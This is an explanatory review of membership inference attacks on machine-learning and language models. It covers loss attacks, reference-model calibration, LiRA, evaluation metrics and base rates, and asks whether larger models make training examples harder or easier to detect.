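# Membership inference and model size: when training data becomes harder to detect as models grow

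## What is membership inference, and how is its success measured?

Membership inference means trying to tell from a trained model whether a particular text, image or record was in its training data. Examples that were in the data are called members, and comparable examples that were not are called non-members. Wu and Cao (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, trace the idea to genomics, where N. Homer and colleagues showed that an outsider could use a database's published statistics to work out whether it included a specific genome. In 2017, Shokri and colleagues applied the idea to machine-learning classifiers, which sort inputs into categories.

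Membership inference matters to several groups. For patients, membership alone can reveal private information. *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks* (Watson, Guo and colleagues, 2021) mentions health records of cancer patients, where being in the training set means having had cancer. Authors and publishers want to know whether a company used their books. The makers of benchmarks, the standard tests for models, want to know whether their questions leaked into the training data and inflated the scores. Privacy auditors run the attack on examples whose membership they already know, to see how much a model reveals about its training data.

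Researchers often say that membership inference weakens as models grow. The largest language models have usually also had the most training data, so this observation doesn't show whether adding parameters by itself makes a training example harder or easier to detect, or how much of the change comes from the additional data.

### What training does to a text

A language model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures how badly it predicts a text. For a text $x$ of $T$ tokens it is the average negative log-probability per token:

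$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

A model's loss on a text is lower when it gives higher probabilities to the tokens that come next. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2 means that the geometric mean of those probabilities is about 13.5%.

To train a model, the developer repeatedly takes a small batch of texts, computes the model's loss on them, and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. One full pass over the data is an epoch, and developers of large language models usually make only about one. For example, the biggest model in Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, had 1,018 million parameters and trained for one epoch on about 51 million web texts, or 20.4 billion tokens.

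Each training step lowers the loss on the texts in that batch. Much of what the model learns, such as grammar and common facts, also helps with texts it has never processed. Some of it, such as an unusual name or an odd turn of phrase, helps only with the text at hand. The membership gap is the change in the model's score on an example, usually its loss, caused by training on that example. An attacker cannot observe this gap directly, because the finished model gives only one loss for the text. The attacker has to estimate what the loss would have been without that text in training, and most of the inventive work in the field goes into that estimate.

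### The game and the loss attack

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, define membership inference as a game, and later work mostly uses some version of it. A challenger draws a training set at random from a population of examples, trains a model on it, and then flips a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the challenger picks an example from the training set. If it lands tails, the challenger draws a fresh example from the same population. The attacker gets the example and access to the model, and must guess how the coin landed.

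Because members and non-members come from the same population, an attacker can do better than chance only by using the model. Researchers can easily break this condition by accident. If the members are news stories from 2022 and the non-members are from 2024, an attacker can succeed by reading the dates. A difference like this between the two sets, unrelated to training, is called a distribution shift. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, attribute some earlier successes on language models to such shifts.

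Attackers usually give each example a score that is higher the more it looks like a member, then label as members all examples whose scores pass a threshold. The loss attack uses the simplest score, the loss with its sign reversed, so a low loss counts as evidence of membership. Yeom and colleagues set the threshold at the model's average training loss, which developers often publish, so the attacker needs only one query to the model.

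They tested the attack on small image classifiers, using equal numbers of members and non-members, and it identified more than 99% of the members. Its precision, the share of examples labeled as members that were members, was 87% on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 categories), 69% on CIFAR-10 (ten categories), and 50.5% on MNIST (handwritten digits), which is about the same as random guessing. These figures imply that the attack also mislabeled roughly 14%, 44% and 97% of the non-members as members.

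These cases differ mostly in their generalisation gap, the amount by which the average loss on new examples exceeds the average loss on training examples. Yeom and colleagues prove an exact link between this gap and an attacker's success. Suppose the loss can never exceed some bound $B$, and the attacker calls an example a non-member with probability equal to its loss divided by $B$. The rate at which the attacker says "non-member" is then higher for new examples than for training examples, by exactly the generalisation gap divided by $B$. So a model that does much better on its training data than on new data necessarily leaks membership. A model can also leak membership without a large gap. Using a deliberately rigged training procedure, Yeom and colleagues produced classifiers that generalised about as well as normal ones and still revealed nearly all of their members.

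*Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) describes another way to choose the threshold. The attacker computes the loss on similar texts known not to be in the training data, then sets the threshold so that 10% of them would be wrongly classified as training data. This controls the false positive rate, but it doesn't fix the loss attack's deeper weakness, which is that some examples have low loss under any model.

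*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) shows that an attack with above-chance accuracy may be able to identify some non-members with confidence, but no members. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, the loss attack guessed right 60% of the time overall. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which should be the most likely members, it was right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest loss, which it labeled non-members, it was right every time.

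### Calibrating with a reference model

In an invented example, a model has a loss of 1.50 on a weather report written in stock phrases and 3.41 on a chemistry paper full of rare compounds. A loss attack would rate the weather report as much more likely to be training data. The losses can then be compared with those of a reference model, a similar model that ideally did not train on either text. If the reference model has a loss of 1.50 on the weather report and 3.46 on the paper, the paper becomes the more likely training text, because the first model predicts it better than its difficulty would suggest.

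Watson and colleagues call this difficulty calibration. In terms of loss, the attacker's score becomes

$$s(x) = L_{\text{ref}}(x) - L_{\text{target}}(x),$$

averaged over several reference models if the attacker has them. Watson and colleagues mostly used one, and calibration helped on most of their datasets. It can also do harm. *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* (2024) points out that the subtraction raises the scores of some non-members with medium or high loss, which the plain loss attack would have cleared correctly.

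For language models, the harder problem is finding a suitable reference model. It should be trained on the same kind of data as the target but share as few documents with it as possible. Duan and colleagues note that this is difficult when developers all collect their training text from the web. If the reference model also trained on the chemistry paper, its loss on the paper will have dropped too, so subtracting that loss removes part of the evidence that the target trained on the paper, as well as correcting for the paper's difficulty.

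### How LiRA works

The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, which Carlini and colleagues introduced, replaces the single reference with many and measures how much their losses vary. In its full form it goes like this:

1. The attacker takes a large pool of examples that includes the ones to test, and trains many reference models, each on a random half of the pool. About half of the models have then trained on any given example.
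2. For one example $x$, the attacker records the loss under the models that trained on it (the "in" models) and under those that did not (the "out" models).
3. The attacker fits a bell curve to each group. That takes two means and two variances.
4. The attacker queries the target model for its own loss on $x$, and computes how likely that value is under each curve.
5. The score is the "in" likelihood divided by the "out" likelihood. A score above the threshold is an accusation.

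For the chemistry paper, suppose the "in" losses centre on 3.40 and the "out" losses on 3.46, each with a standard deviation of 0.03. The target's loss of 3.41 is then about 3.8 times as likely if it trained on the paper as if it didn't. With a standard deviation of 0.3, that ratio would be almost exactly 1. Subtracting a reference loss would give the same score in both cases.

LiRA uses a ratio because of the Neyman–Pearson lemma: among all tests with a given false positive rate, the likelihood ratio test catches the most members. LiRA only approximates this test, since it reduces the target model to its loss on one example and assumes that the losses follow bell curves. For image classifiers, Carlini and colleagues first rescale the model's confidence $p$ to $\log(p/(1-p))$, because the raw losses are far from bell-shaped. Hayes and colleagues adapted the attack to language models and found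 that the loss worked better than the logits, the raw outputs from which the model computes probabilities.

The attack also has an offline form that takes less compute. The attacker trains only "out" models, which can be done before knowing which examples to test, and measures how unusual the target's loss on $x$ would be for a model that never trained on $x$.

The gains are large at low false-positive rates. Carlini and colleagues set each attack's threshold on CIFAR-10 so that it misclassified one non-member in a thousand as a member. At that threshold, the loss attack identified no members. Subtracting the average "out" loss raised the share of members identified to 1.3%, while the offline form of LiRA reached 7.1% and the full form 8.4%. These improvements require more computing time. A CIFAR-10 model takes minutes to train, so training 256 of them is practical, whereas Hayes and colleagues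 trained more than 4,000 language models for their experiments.

A model's average generalisation gap tends to track its vulnerability to membership inference, but it seems a poor substitute for running the attack itself. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) finds a strong relationship between LiRA's success and the ratio of test loss to training loss, and proposes the ratio as an easily computed warning sign. Carlini and colleagues saw the same general trend with accuracy in place of loss, but they also found that some models were 100 times more vulnerable than others with identical gaps.

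### AUC and the true-positive rate

At each threshold, an attack has a true-positive rate (TPR), the share of members it labels as members, and a false-positive rate (FPR), the share of non-members it labels as members. Lowering the threshold raises both. Plotting TPR against FPR over all thresholds gives the ROC curve, and the area under this curve (AUC) is the most common summary of an attack's performance. The AUC equals the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 means random guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

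If member scores and non-member scores form two bell curves of equal width whose means lie $d$ standard deviations apart, there is a simple conversion. The difference between a random member's score and a random non-member's has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, and the AUC is the chance that this difference is positive:

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. Under the same assumption, the TPR at 1% FPR is $\Phi(d - 2.33)$, since 1% of a bell curve lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean.

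| Separation $d$ | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 3.4% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 9.2% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 75% |

The quantity $d$ is the membership gap divided by the spread of the scores, so calibration can raise $d$ by reducing the spread. Suppose training on a text lowers its loss by 0.05, while losses vary between texts with a standard deviation of 0.5. Then $d$ is 0.1, and the loss attack does little better than guessing. If subtracting a reference value from each loss reduces the standard deviation to 0.05, $d$ rises to 1, although the model leaks as much as before. More parameters or more data could change the gap, the spread, or both.

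Real scores may not follow the table. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) measured an AUC of 0.767 for one attack on a language model. If the scores for members and non-members formed equally wide bell curves, that AUC would correspond to a TPR of about 10% at 1% FPR, but the measured TPR was 3.8%.

An attack can have near-chance accuracy on average and still expose a few people, which is why Carlini and colleagues object to averages. They compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses about everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about each user. Both have the same accuracy, but only the first is a danger to anybody. They recommend reporting the TPR at a low FPR, such as 0.1% or even 0.001%. Work on language models often uses 1%, partly because measuring a lower rate takes many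 more non-members. With 100 non-members, even the threshold for a 1% FPR depends on a single score.

### Why base rates matter

Neither measure says how often an accusation is right. That also depends on how common members are among the candidates. If a share $p$ of the candidates are members, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \cdot \text{TPR}}{p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p)\cdot \text{FPR}}.$$

The share of an attack's positive predictions that are correct depends on how many of the candidates are members, even when the model and the attack stay the same. For example, an attack that identifies 4% of members at a 1% false positive rate might be run on 10,000 candidates. If half are members, it flags 200 of the 5,000 members and 50 of the 5,000 non-members, so 80% of its positive predictions are correct. If one in a hundred is a member, it flags 4 of the 100 members and 99 of the 9,900 non-members,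 so about 4% are correct.

Banaei and colleagues report the same effect for the attack they measured. At a 1% false positive rate, its precision was 79% when half of the candidates were members, 17% when 5% were, and 0.8% when 0.2% were.

Experiments nearly always follow the original game in giving each candidate a one-half chance of being in the training set. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) objects that a training set is often a small part of the population it comes from, so a prior of one half makes the attack look more successful than it would be in practice. That seems right for hospital records or private letters. It is less clear for a widely copied web page and a model whose developers gathered most of the public web, where one half might even be too low. The prior has to be estimated from knowledge about the candidates, since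 it can't be measured by experiments on the model.

Outside the laboratory, a false-positive rate of 1% is hard to guarantee. To set the threshold, an attacker needs examples that were certainly not in the training data but otherwise resemble the candidates. Hayes and colleagues call obtaining them an unresolved problem, because it takes cooperation or data from model developers and data owners. If the threshold is slightly off and the true false-positive rate in the example above is 2% instead of 1%, precision falls from 80% to 67% when half of the candidates are members, and from about 4% to 2% when one in a hundred is.

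## Should more parameters make training examples easier or harder to detect?

If adding parameters makes a model generalise better, it should also make the model's training examples harder to detect. A model that generalises well gives a new article nearly as low a loss as an article from its training data, so the loss attack has difficulty telling the two apart.

*Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) tests whether a model was trained on text about a particular entity. Its attack did worse on Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct than on OpenLLaMA-7B, which has about a tenth as many parameters. The paper's explanation is that very large models have "superior generalization" and spread their memory of an entity over many internal pathways, "making membership traces harder to isolate". The comparison doesn't support that explanation because the models differ in more than size. Qwen was trained on 18 trillion tokens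 that outsiders cannot inspect, and its developers also tuned it to follow instructions. Either difference could have weakened the attack even if parameter count had no effect.

The idea that models which generalise well are harder to attack predates large language models. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) sums up earlier work on classifiers by calling such models "almost immune" to the usual attacks. Wu and Cao apply the same reasoning to language models. They argue that loss-based attacks raise false alarms because a well-trained model also does well on unseen text. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* makes the related argument that large, diverse training sets protect their members, and that experimenters exaggerate the risk by training on small subsets. However, that argument is about data rather than model size, so it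 would apply to a small model too.

*SoK* (2024), a survey of ways to protect fine-tuned language models, calls it a "common assumption" that models with more parameters memorise more and are therefore easier to attack. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) compared two models with very different parameter counts and found that the larger one had a wider gap between training and test accuracy and was easier to attack.

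### What the theory of generalisation guarantees

The best theoretical support for the claim comes from Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*. They study compute-optimal models, which train on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that the Chinchilla scaling law recommends for a fixed computing budget. A compute-optimal model with ten times the parameters therefore also gets ten times the data. Finzi and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

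$$L_{\text{new}} \le L_{\text{train}} + C\log V + \Sigma\sqrt{C} + \sqrt{2C} + Q, \qquad C \approx \frac{N}{D}\, b \log 2.$$

Here $L_{\text{train}}$ is the average loss per token on the training data. $L_{\text{new}}$ is what that average would be if each token were redrawn from real language, with the text before it unchanged. The model has $N$ parameters, $D$ training tokens and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens.

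The proof treats the model as a compressed file. It rounds each parameter to $b$ bits, which adds $Q$ to the loss. $C$ is then roughly the size of the file per training token. A model whose file is small compared with its training data cannot have fitted much of the noise in that data, so a small $C$ gives a tight bound. $\Sigma$ measures how much the loss varies from token to token, and the $\sqrt{2C}$ term comes from slightly smoothing the model's predictions so that no single token has a very large loss.

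In a worked example with 3-bit rounding and a vocabulary of 50,000, the added terms come to about 1.8 nats per token (the nat is the unit of loss under natural logarithms), while the training loss is about 2. This ceiling on the gap is very loose, since Finzi and colleagues note that the gap in real language models tends to be extremely small. If it were really 1.8, members would be easy to detect.

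They care more about how the bound changes with size. They computed it for Pythia, a family of open language models with public training data, using checkpoints saved at about 20 tokens per parameter. $\Sigma$ and the rounding cost both fell as the models grew, but they contribute only a fraction of a nat. The largest terms depend on $C$, which stays the same when $N$ and $D$ grow in proportion and the rounding stays at four bits.

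Finzi and colleagues make $C$ shrink by replacing the file size with an estimate, based on the training loss curve, of how much information the model took from its data. For Pythia, this estimate grows roughly as the square root of $N$, so a model four times as large, trained on four times as many tokens, would hold only twice the information, or half as much per token. This is probably the strongest form of the claim, since it gives a reason why the average text would leave a fainter trace in a larger model. But the estimate is an upper limit, and for models of Pythia's size it gives a weaker bound than counting bits does. The two bounds would cross at around 20 to 30 billion parameters.

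The result applies to models whose training data grow with their size. If a developer adds parameters but keeps the data fixed, $N/D$ rises, which raises $C$ and loosens the bound. The bound also covers an average over all tokens, whereas membership inference concerns single texts. Finzi and colleagues leave open how prediction of single tokens relates to whole sequences.

The word "overparameterised", which often appears in this argument, doesn't fit these models well either. It describes a model with more parameters than it needs to fit its training data exactly. With 20 tokens per parameter and a loss of about 2 nats per token, a language model would have to store about 58 bits in each parameter to reproduce its whole training set, but developers usually use 16 or 32 bits per parameter. The term suits image classifiers, which routinely reach 100% accuracy on their training data, and most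 of the theory linking parameters to privacy is about such models.

### A tiny gap can be enough

An example's membership gap is the difference in loss on that example between a model that did not train on it and one that did. The average of this gap over many randomly chosen examples is the generalisation gap, give or take the effect of having one more example in the training set. A small average doesn't rule out a successful attack, because the noise may be even smaller, or the gap may be much larger for some examples than for others.

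The proven results are consistent with this. The theorem of Yeom and colleagues shows that a large generalisation gap guarantees a leak, and *Fundamental Limits of Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2023) mentions later work that uses the gap to prove a lower bound on the attacker's success, but none of this work proves an upper bound. *Fundamental Limits* finds that attack accuracy depends instead on a quantity it interprets as the stability of the training algorithm, roughly how little the trained model depends on any one example.

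The role of noise is easiest to follow in a model that consists of nothing but an average. Suppose a hospital has $n$ patients and describes each by $d$ traits, coded $+1$ or $-1$. (In this section $d$ counts traits; it is not the separation between score curves.) Each trait is a fair coin flip, independent of the others. The hospital publishes only the average of each trait, a list $q$ of $d$ numbers, which plays the part of the model's parameters. An attacker who knows a person's traits $y$ computes the inner product

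$$s(y) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} y_j\, q_j .$$

For someone who was never a patient, each term is as likely to be positive as negative, so the score averages 0. Each $q_j$ is an average of $n$ coin flips and has variance $1/n$. Adding $d$ independent terms gives a variance of $d/n$, or a standard deviation of $\sqrt{d/n}$.

For a patient, $q$ contains the patient's own traits with weight $1/n$. That part contributes $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j y_j^2 = d/n$ to the score. The other patients contribute noise, with almost exactly the same standard deviation as before. Members and non-members therefore lie

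$$\frac{d/n}{\sqrt{d/n}} = \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

standard deviations apart.

With 1,000 traits and 1,000 patients, the separation is 1 and the AUC is about 0.76. Increasing the number of patients to 100,000 lowers the separation to 0.1 and the AUC to about 0.53. Doubling only the traits raises the AUC from 0.76 to 0.84, but doubling both traits and patients leaves it unchanged.

The generalisation gap misses most of this. Take the squared difference between a person's traits and the published averages as the loss. Per trait, it averages $1 - 1/n$ for patients and $1 + 1/n$ for everyone else, a gap of $2/n$ however many traits there are. With 100,000 patients the gap is 0.00002. At 1,000 traits that is hopeless for an attacker. At 10 million traits the separation is 10, and the attacker can identify practically every patient, although the gap per trait is still 0.00002. The extra traits have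 averaged away the noise. (This is also just the loss attack: with traits of $\pm 1$, ranking people by loss and ranking them by inner product give the same order.)

Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed how to detect a person who had contributed less than 0.1% of the DNA in a mixture by adding up weak evidence from many SNPs, the places in the genome where people commonly differ. According to Dwork, Smith and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Traceability from Trace Amounts*, the result surprised genomics researchers and led the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust to restrict access to averaged genetic data.

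Visscher and Hill (2009), in *The Limits of Individual Identification from Sample Allele Frequencies*, calculated that the power of identification is roughly proportional to the number of independent SNPs divided by the sample size, which is the square of the separation above. The square-root rule is now commonly used in practice. *A Prospective Analysis of Genetic Variants Associated with Human Lifespan*, which used data from AncestryDNA customers, cites the rule as a reason for publishing results on only some of the SNPs.

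Real traits are not fair coin flips, so the attacker also has to know what is normal in the population. Dwork and colleagues subtract the score of a reference person drawn from the same population, who serves the same purpose as a reference model in attacks on machine learning. Dwork, Smith and colleagues (2017) explain in *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data* that an attacker with exact averages and a reference group of about $n$ people needs a number of traits proportional to $n$. With a single reference person, the attacker needs on the order of $n^2$ traits.

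An extra trait in a published average helps an attacker more than an extra parameter in a neural network does. Each new trait adds independent information about every patient, whereas a wider network has more parameters with which to store the same text. We therefore shouldn't expect $\sqrt{d/n}$ to give the right AUC when $d$ is a language model's parameter count and $n$ is its number of training tokens. The direction of the effect does seem to carry over, since *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) finds that attacks on an average example fail once the dataset is too large for the model.

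### Parameters in regression

Adding parameters to an average also adds facts about each person. In *Parameters or Privacy*, Tan, Mason and colleagues (2022) study what happens when the examples stay the same and only the model grows. They use linear regression, which is simple enough to solve exactly. Each of the $n$ training points has $D$ random features and a label that depends slightly on every feature, plus some noise. The model uses only the first $p$ features, with one parameter for each. When $p$ exceeds $n$, infinitely many parameter settings fit the training labels perfectly, and training picks the one with the smallest parameters overall.

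The attacker gets a candidate's features and the model's prediction, but not the true label. The label would make membership trivial to infer, since every member has a loss of exactly zero.

The model's prediction for a member equals the label, so predictions for members vary as much as labels do, regardless of the number of parameters. Its prediction for a new point shrinks towards zero as $p$ grows, because the model has spread its fit over many features. In a sufficiently large model, a prediction far from zero is therefore evidence that the point is a member. Tan and colleagues derive the exact success rate of the best attack of this type. Its membership advantage, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, approaches 1 as $p$ and $D$ become much larger than $n$.

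The table uses the settings of one of the paper's simulations, with 400 training points, 20,000 features and a noise variance of 1. The advantage follows from the paper's theorem, and the test error is the same regression model's mean squared error on new points.

| Parameters | Test error | Membership advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 3.9 | 0.00 |
| 4,000 | 2.2 | 0.49 |
| 20,000 | 2.0 | 0.73 |

Training error is zero in every row, so the test error equals the generalisation gap. The gap halves while the attacker goes from guessing to identifying most members, so a model that generalises better does not necessarily leak less.

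This example is rather artificial, though. The largest model's test error of 2.0 is no better than that of a model that always predicts zero, so it has memorised 400 labels and learned almost nothing else. Between 400 and 800 parameters, the advantage instead falls as parameters increase, because predictions for new points are at first more spread out than the labels, and their spread gradually shrinks to match. Tan and colleagues regard that range as unimportant in practice, since such models predict badly. They found the same rise in vulnerability with three more complex kinds of model, including a network with random nonlinear features.

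They also found, to their surprise, that ridge regularisation, which penalises large parameters and is a standard way to reduce overfitting, makes members easier to detect in this overparameterised regression.

### How regularisation can reverse the effect

A later paper with some of the same authors, *A Blessing of Dimensionality in Membership Inference through Regularization* (Tan, LeJeune and colleagues, 2023), reaches a more hopeful conclusion about classifiers. It again finds that adding parameters alone improves accuracy and reduces privacy, but a developer can change the regularisation along with the size. For neural networks, the paper uses early stopping, which means ending the training before the model fits its data too closely. Stopping earlier eventually lowers accuracy and improves privacy, so each width of network has its own trade-off curve. In several of the paper's settings,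 a wide network that stopped early leaked less than a narrow one with the same accuracy.

Their theory covers logistic regression, a linear model for sorting examples into two classes, with ridge regularisation. It contains a formula that comes close to describing the membership gap itself. Let $v$ be the raw score that the model would give an example if it had not trained on it. In the limit of many examples and many parameters, training on the example moves the score to the value $w$ that minimises

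$$\gamma\,\ell(y, w) + \tfrac{1}{2}(w - v)^2,$$

where $\ell(y,w)$ is the loss on the example's label $y$. The first term pulls the score towards the correct label, the second holds it near $v$, and the number $\gamma$, which is the same for every example, sets the strength of the pull. If the model would have classified the example correctly and confidently anyway, the loss is almost flat at $v$ and the score barely moves. If the label would have come as a surprise, the score moves by nearly $\gamma$.

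In this account, the developer's choices affect privacy through $\gamma$, and a larger model can be more private if the regularisation keeps $\gamma$ small. Tan and colleagues raise the question of which losses, features and kinds of regularisation achieve that, and it remains open. Their findings don't contradict the earlier finding on ridge regression, where the attacker judged candidates by the size of the prediction and never learned the label.

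Large language models usually train in a single pass over their data, which is close to an extreme form of early stopping. The early-stopped networks are therefore probably a better guide to language models than a regression that fits every label exactly. But they show only that a larger model can be more private at equal accuracy, and developers normally build larger models to get higher accuracy.

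### Which examples larger models memorise more

The formula for logistic regression implies that training moves surprising examples furthest. *What do larger image classifiers memorise?* (Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2023) measured something very similar in real networks. Its memorisation score for an image is the chance that a model trained on the image labels it correctly, minus the chance that a model not trained on it does. This is the membership gap, expressed as a difference in accuracy instead of loss.

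To estimate it, they trained 400 models of each size, each on a random 70% of the images, so about 280 models of each size had trained on any given image and about 120 had not. On CIFAR-100, they compared ResNets, a common type of image classifier, with 8 to 110 layers. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, they compared five sizes of the smaller MobileNet design.

On CIFAR-100, the average memorisation score rose as models grew to 20 layers, then fell slightly. By then, accuracy on training images had reached about 100%, while accuracy on left-out images kept improving, so the difference between them shrank. On ImageNet, the models never fitted all their training images, and the average score rose with size throughout. Larger models therefore memorise less on average only once they are big enough to fit all their training data.

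Scores for individual images varied much more than the averages. Lukasik and colleagues sorted the CIFAR-100 images by how their scores changed from the smallest network to the largest, first ignoring changes smaller than 0.05 and then changes smaller than 0.10.

| Memorisation as the network grows | Ignoring changes under 0.05 | Ignoring changes under 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | 17.5% | 29.8% |
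| Rises, then falls | 31.6% | 18.7% |
| Falls | 14.5% | 10.5% |
| Stays about the same | 24.3% | 39.5% |
| Other | 12.1% | 1.6% |

These counts don't match the claim in the paper's abstract that larger models memorise most examples less. Lukasik and colleagues kept that claim in the 2024 journal version. Under either threshold, more images have scores that rise than scores that fall. Even with the images whose scores rise and then fall included, the falling group makes up only 46% or 29% of images, depending on the threshold. The data do support the claim that scores become more polarised as networks grow, with more images scoring near 0 and more scoring near 1.

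The images with rising scores were often ambiguous or mislabeled. One was a photograph in the sunflower category that also showed a bee. This makes sense given how the two halves of the score change with network size. A small network may occasionally give a mislabeled picture its official label by mistake. A large network that hasn't trained on the picture recognises what is in it, so its chance of giving the official label drops towards zero. If the same large network does train on the picture, it has enough capacity to learn the wrong label as an exception. Better generalisation therefore widens the gap between the two halves.

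Something similar could happen with text. Suppose training lowers the loss by 0.001 on each of 999 ordinary documents and by 1.0 on one document full of invented words. The average gap is 0.002, so if losses have a standard deviation of 0.5 across documents, the loss attack's overall AUC is indistinguishable from 0.5. But the odd document's loss has fallen by two standard deviations. An attacker with a good reference model could find it easily, even if the plain loss attack missed it.

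Detection also depends on how signs of membership are spread within a text. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) plots the losses of members and non-members for GPT-2 language models and finds that they overlap heavily, without the long tail that sets some images apart in classifiers. One reason it gives is that a text's loss averages over many tokens, most of which carry no sign of membership. The models may still have memorised some of their training data. The same paper describes large language models as achieving "excellent generalization while simultaneously memorizing training data".

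*Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models* (2018) showed directly that models that generalise well can still expose particular examples. Among 20,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, the dataset on which Yeom and colleagues' loss attack did hardly better than guessing, it found 16 whose membership an attacker could infer with more than 90% precision in 74% of the models. Regularisation made the models generalise better but did not reliably protect such records. In another image dataset, an attacker could still infer one picture's membership with 100% precision in 34% of the regularised models.

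Sixteen records in 20,000 would hardly move an average. Examples outside such a tail may also leave a trace that a single loss cannot reveal. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* studied what happens when a developer deletes someone's data and retrains, so that an attacker can query the model both before and after. On one well-generalised classifier, the usual attack had an AUC of 0.497. Comparing the two versions of the model raised the AUC to 0.882, because the second version gave the attacker the output of a model that had not trained on the example, which attackers normally have to estimate.

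## How does the amount of data per parameter affect detection?

In the hospital example, an attacker's success depended only on the number of published traits per patient. For language models, it seems to depend similarly on the number of parameters per training token. John Morris and colleagues studied this ratio in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025; published at the ICML conference in 2026 as *How much can language models memorize?*). They trained hundreds of language models, estimated how much information each could store, and fitted a formula that predicts the success of a loss attack from that capacity and the amount of training data.

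### Counting memorised bits

A language model can be used to compress text. If it gives a text $x$ the probability $p(x)$, a standard coding method can store $x$ in about $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits. Training on a text raises its probability, so the text takes fewer bits to store.

A short code doesn't necessarily mean the model memorised the text, though. A model that can do arithmetic gives a high probability to the correct digits of $2^{100}$ even if they were never in its training data. Morris and colleagues therefore divide the information a model holds about its training data into generalisation, which concerns the process that produces such data, and unintended memorisation, which concerns the particular dataset.

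To estimate unintended memorisation, they compare the target model with a reference model that represents what can be known about text in general. The number of memorised bits in a text is roughly

$$m(x) = \max\left(0,\; \log_2 \frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right).$$

If a text takes 240 bits to encode with the reference model and 225 with the target model, the target has memorised 15 bits of it. If it takes 250 bits with the target, the memorised amount is zero. This is the same calculation as difficulty calibration, except that negative values are set to zero and the result is in bits for the whole text instead of nats per token.

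The estimate of memorisation depends on the reference model, which in this case was a large model trained on the full data distribution. With a weaker reference model, some of what the target model had learned about English in general would count as memorisation.

### How random strings measure capacity

Random strings avoid the need for a reference model because they contain no general patterns to learn. Morris and colleagues built each string from 64 tokens, drawn independently and uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries $\log_2 2048 = 11$ bits, so a string carries 704 bits. No model can encode new strings in fewer than 704 bits on average, so if it uses fewer bits for a training string, it must have stored the difference during training.

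They trained small GPT-style models on larger and larger sets of such strings, for a million steps each. The total number of memorised bits at first kept up with the size of the dataset, then levelled off, and they took the highest total as the model's capacity. Capacity grew in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with a million parameters can thus store about 3.6 million bits, or the content of about 5,100 strings. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision did not hold training data.

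Tan, Du and Feng (2026) repeated the measurement on a model with 2.2 million parameters in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* and got 3.95 bits per parameter, close to the original figure for 32-bit training. Their models saved less than a quarter of a bit on strings they had not trained on, which confirms that the method measures little besides stored strings. The result rose with longer training, from 3.04 after 16,000 steps to 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000, and was still rising slowly.

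They also measured LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that a developer trains on top of a frozen model. The adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, depending on their size and which layers they modified.

Other set-ups give different figures. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained two-layer models to attach one random label to each short input, and found a capacity of about 0.79 bits per parameter. So the figure of 3.6 is not universal, and it probably doesn't hold even for all transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models.

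Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*. They argue that earlier studies, including the one by Morris and colleagues, underestimated capacity because they trained too briefly and tuned their training settings too little. In their own experiments, they searched for the smallest model that could perfectly learn a given number of random facts, from 45 to 49,920. The width it needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so capacity grew exponentially with width.

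This result doesn't rule out a fixed number of bits per parameter, because the comparison leaves out many of the parameters. A language model has a list of parameters for every token in its vocabulary, and in these experiments the vocabulary grew with the number of facts. Basareh and colleagues report those parameters separately from the ones whose number grows so slowly. A network with 16-bit parameters can't store more than 16 bits per parameter, however well it is trained, so at large enough scale the token lists must hold much of the information. The criticism about tuning may still be right, in which case 3.6 bits per parameter is too low.

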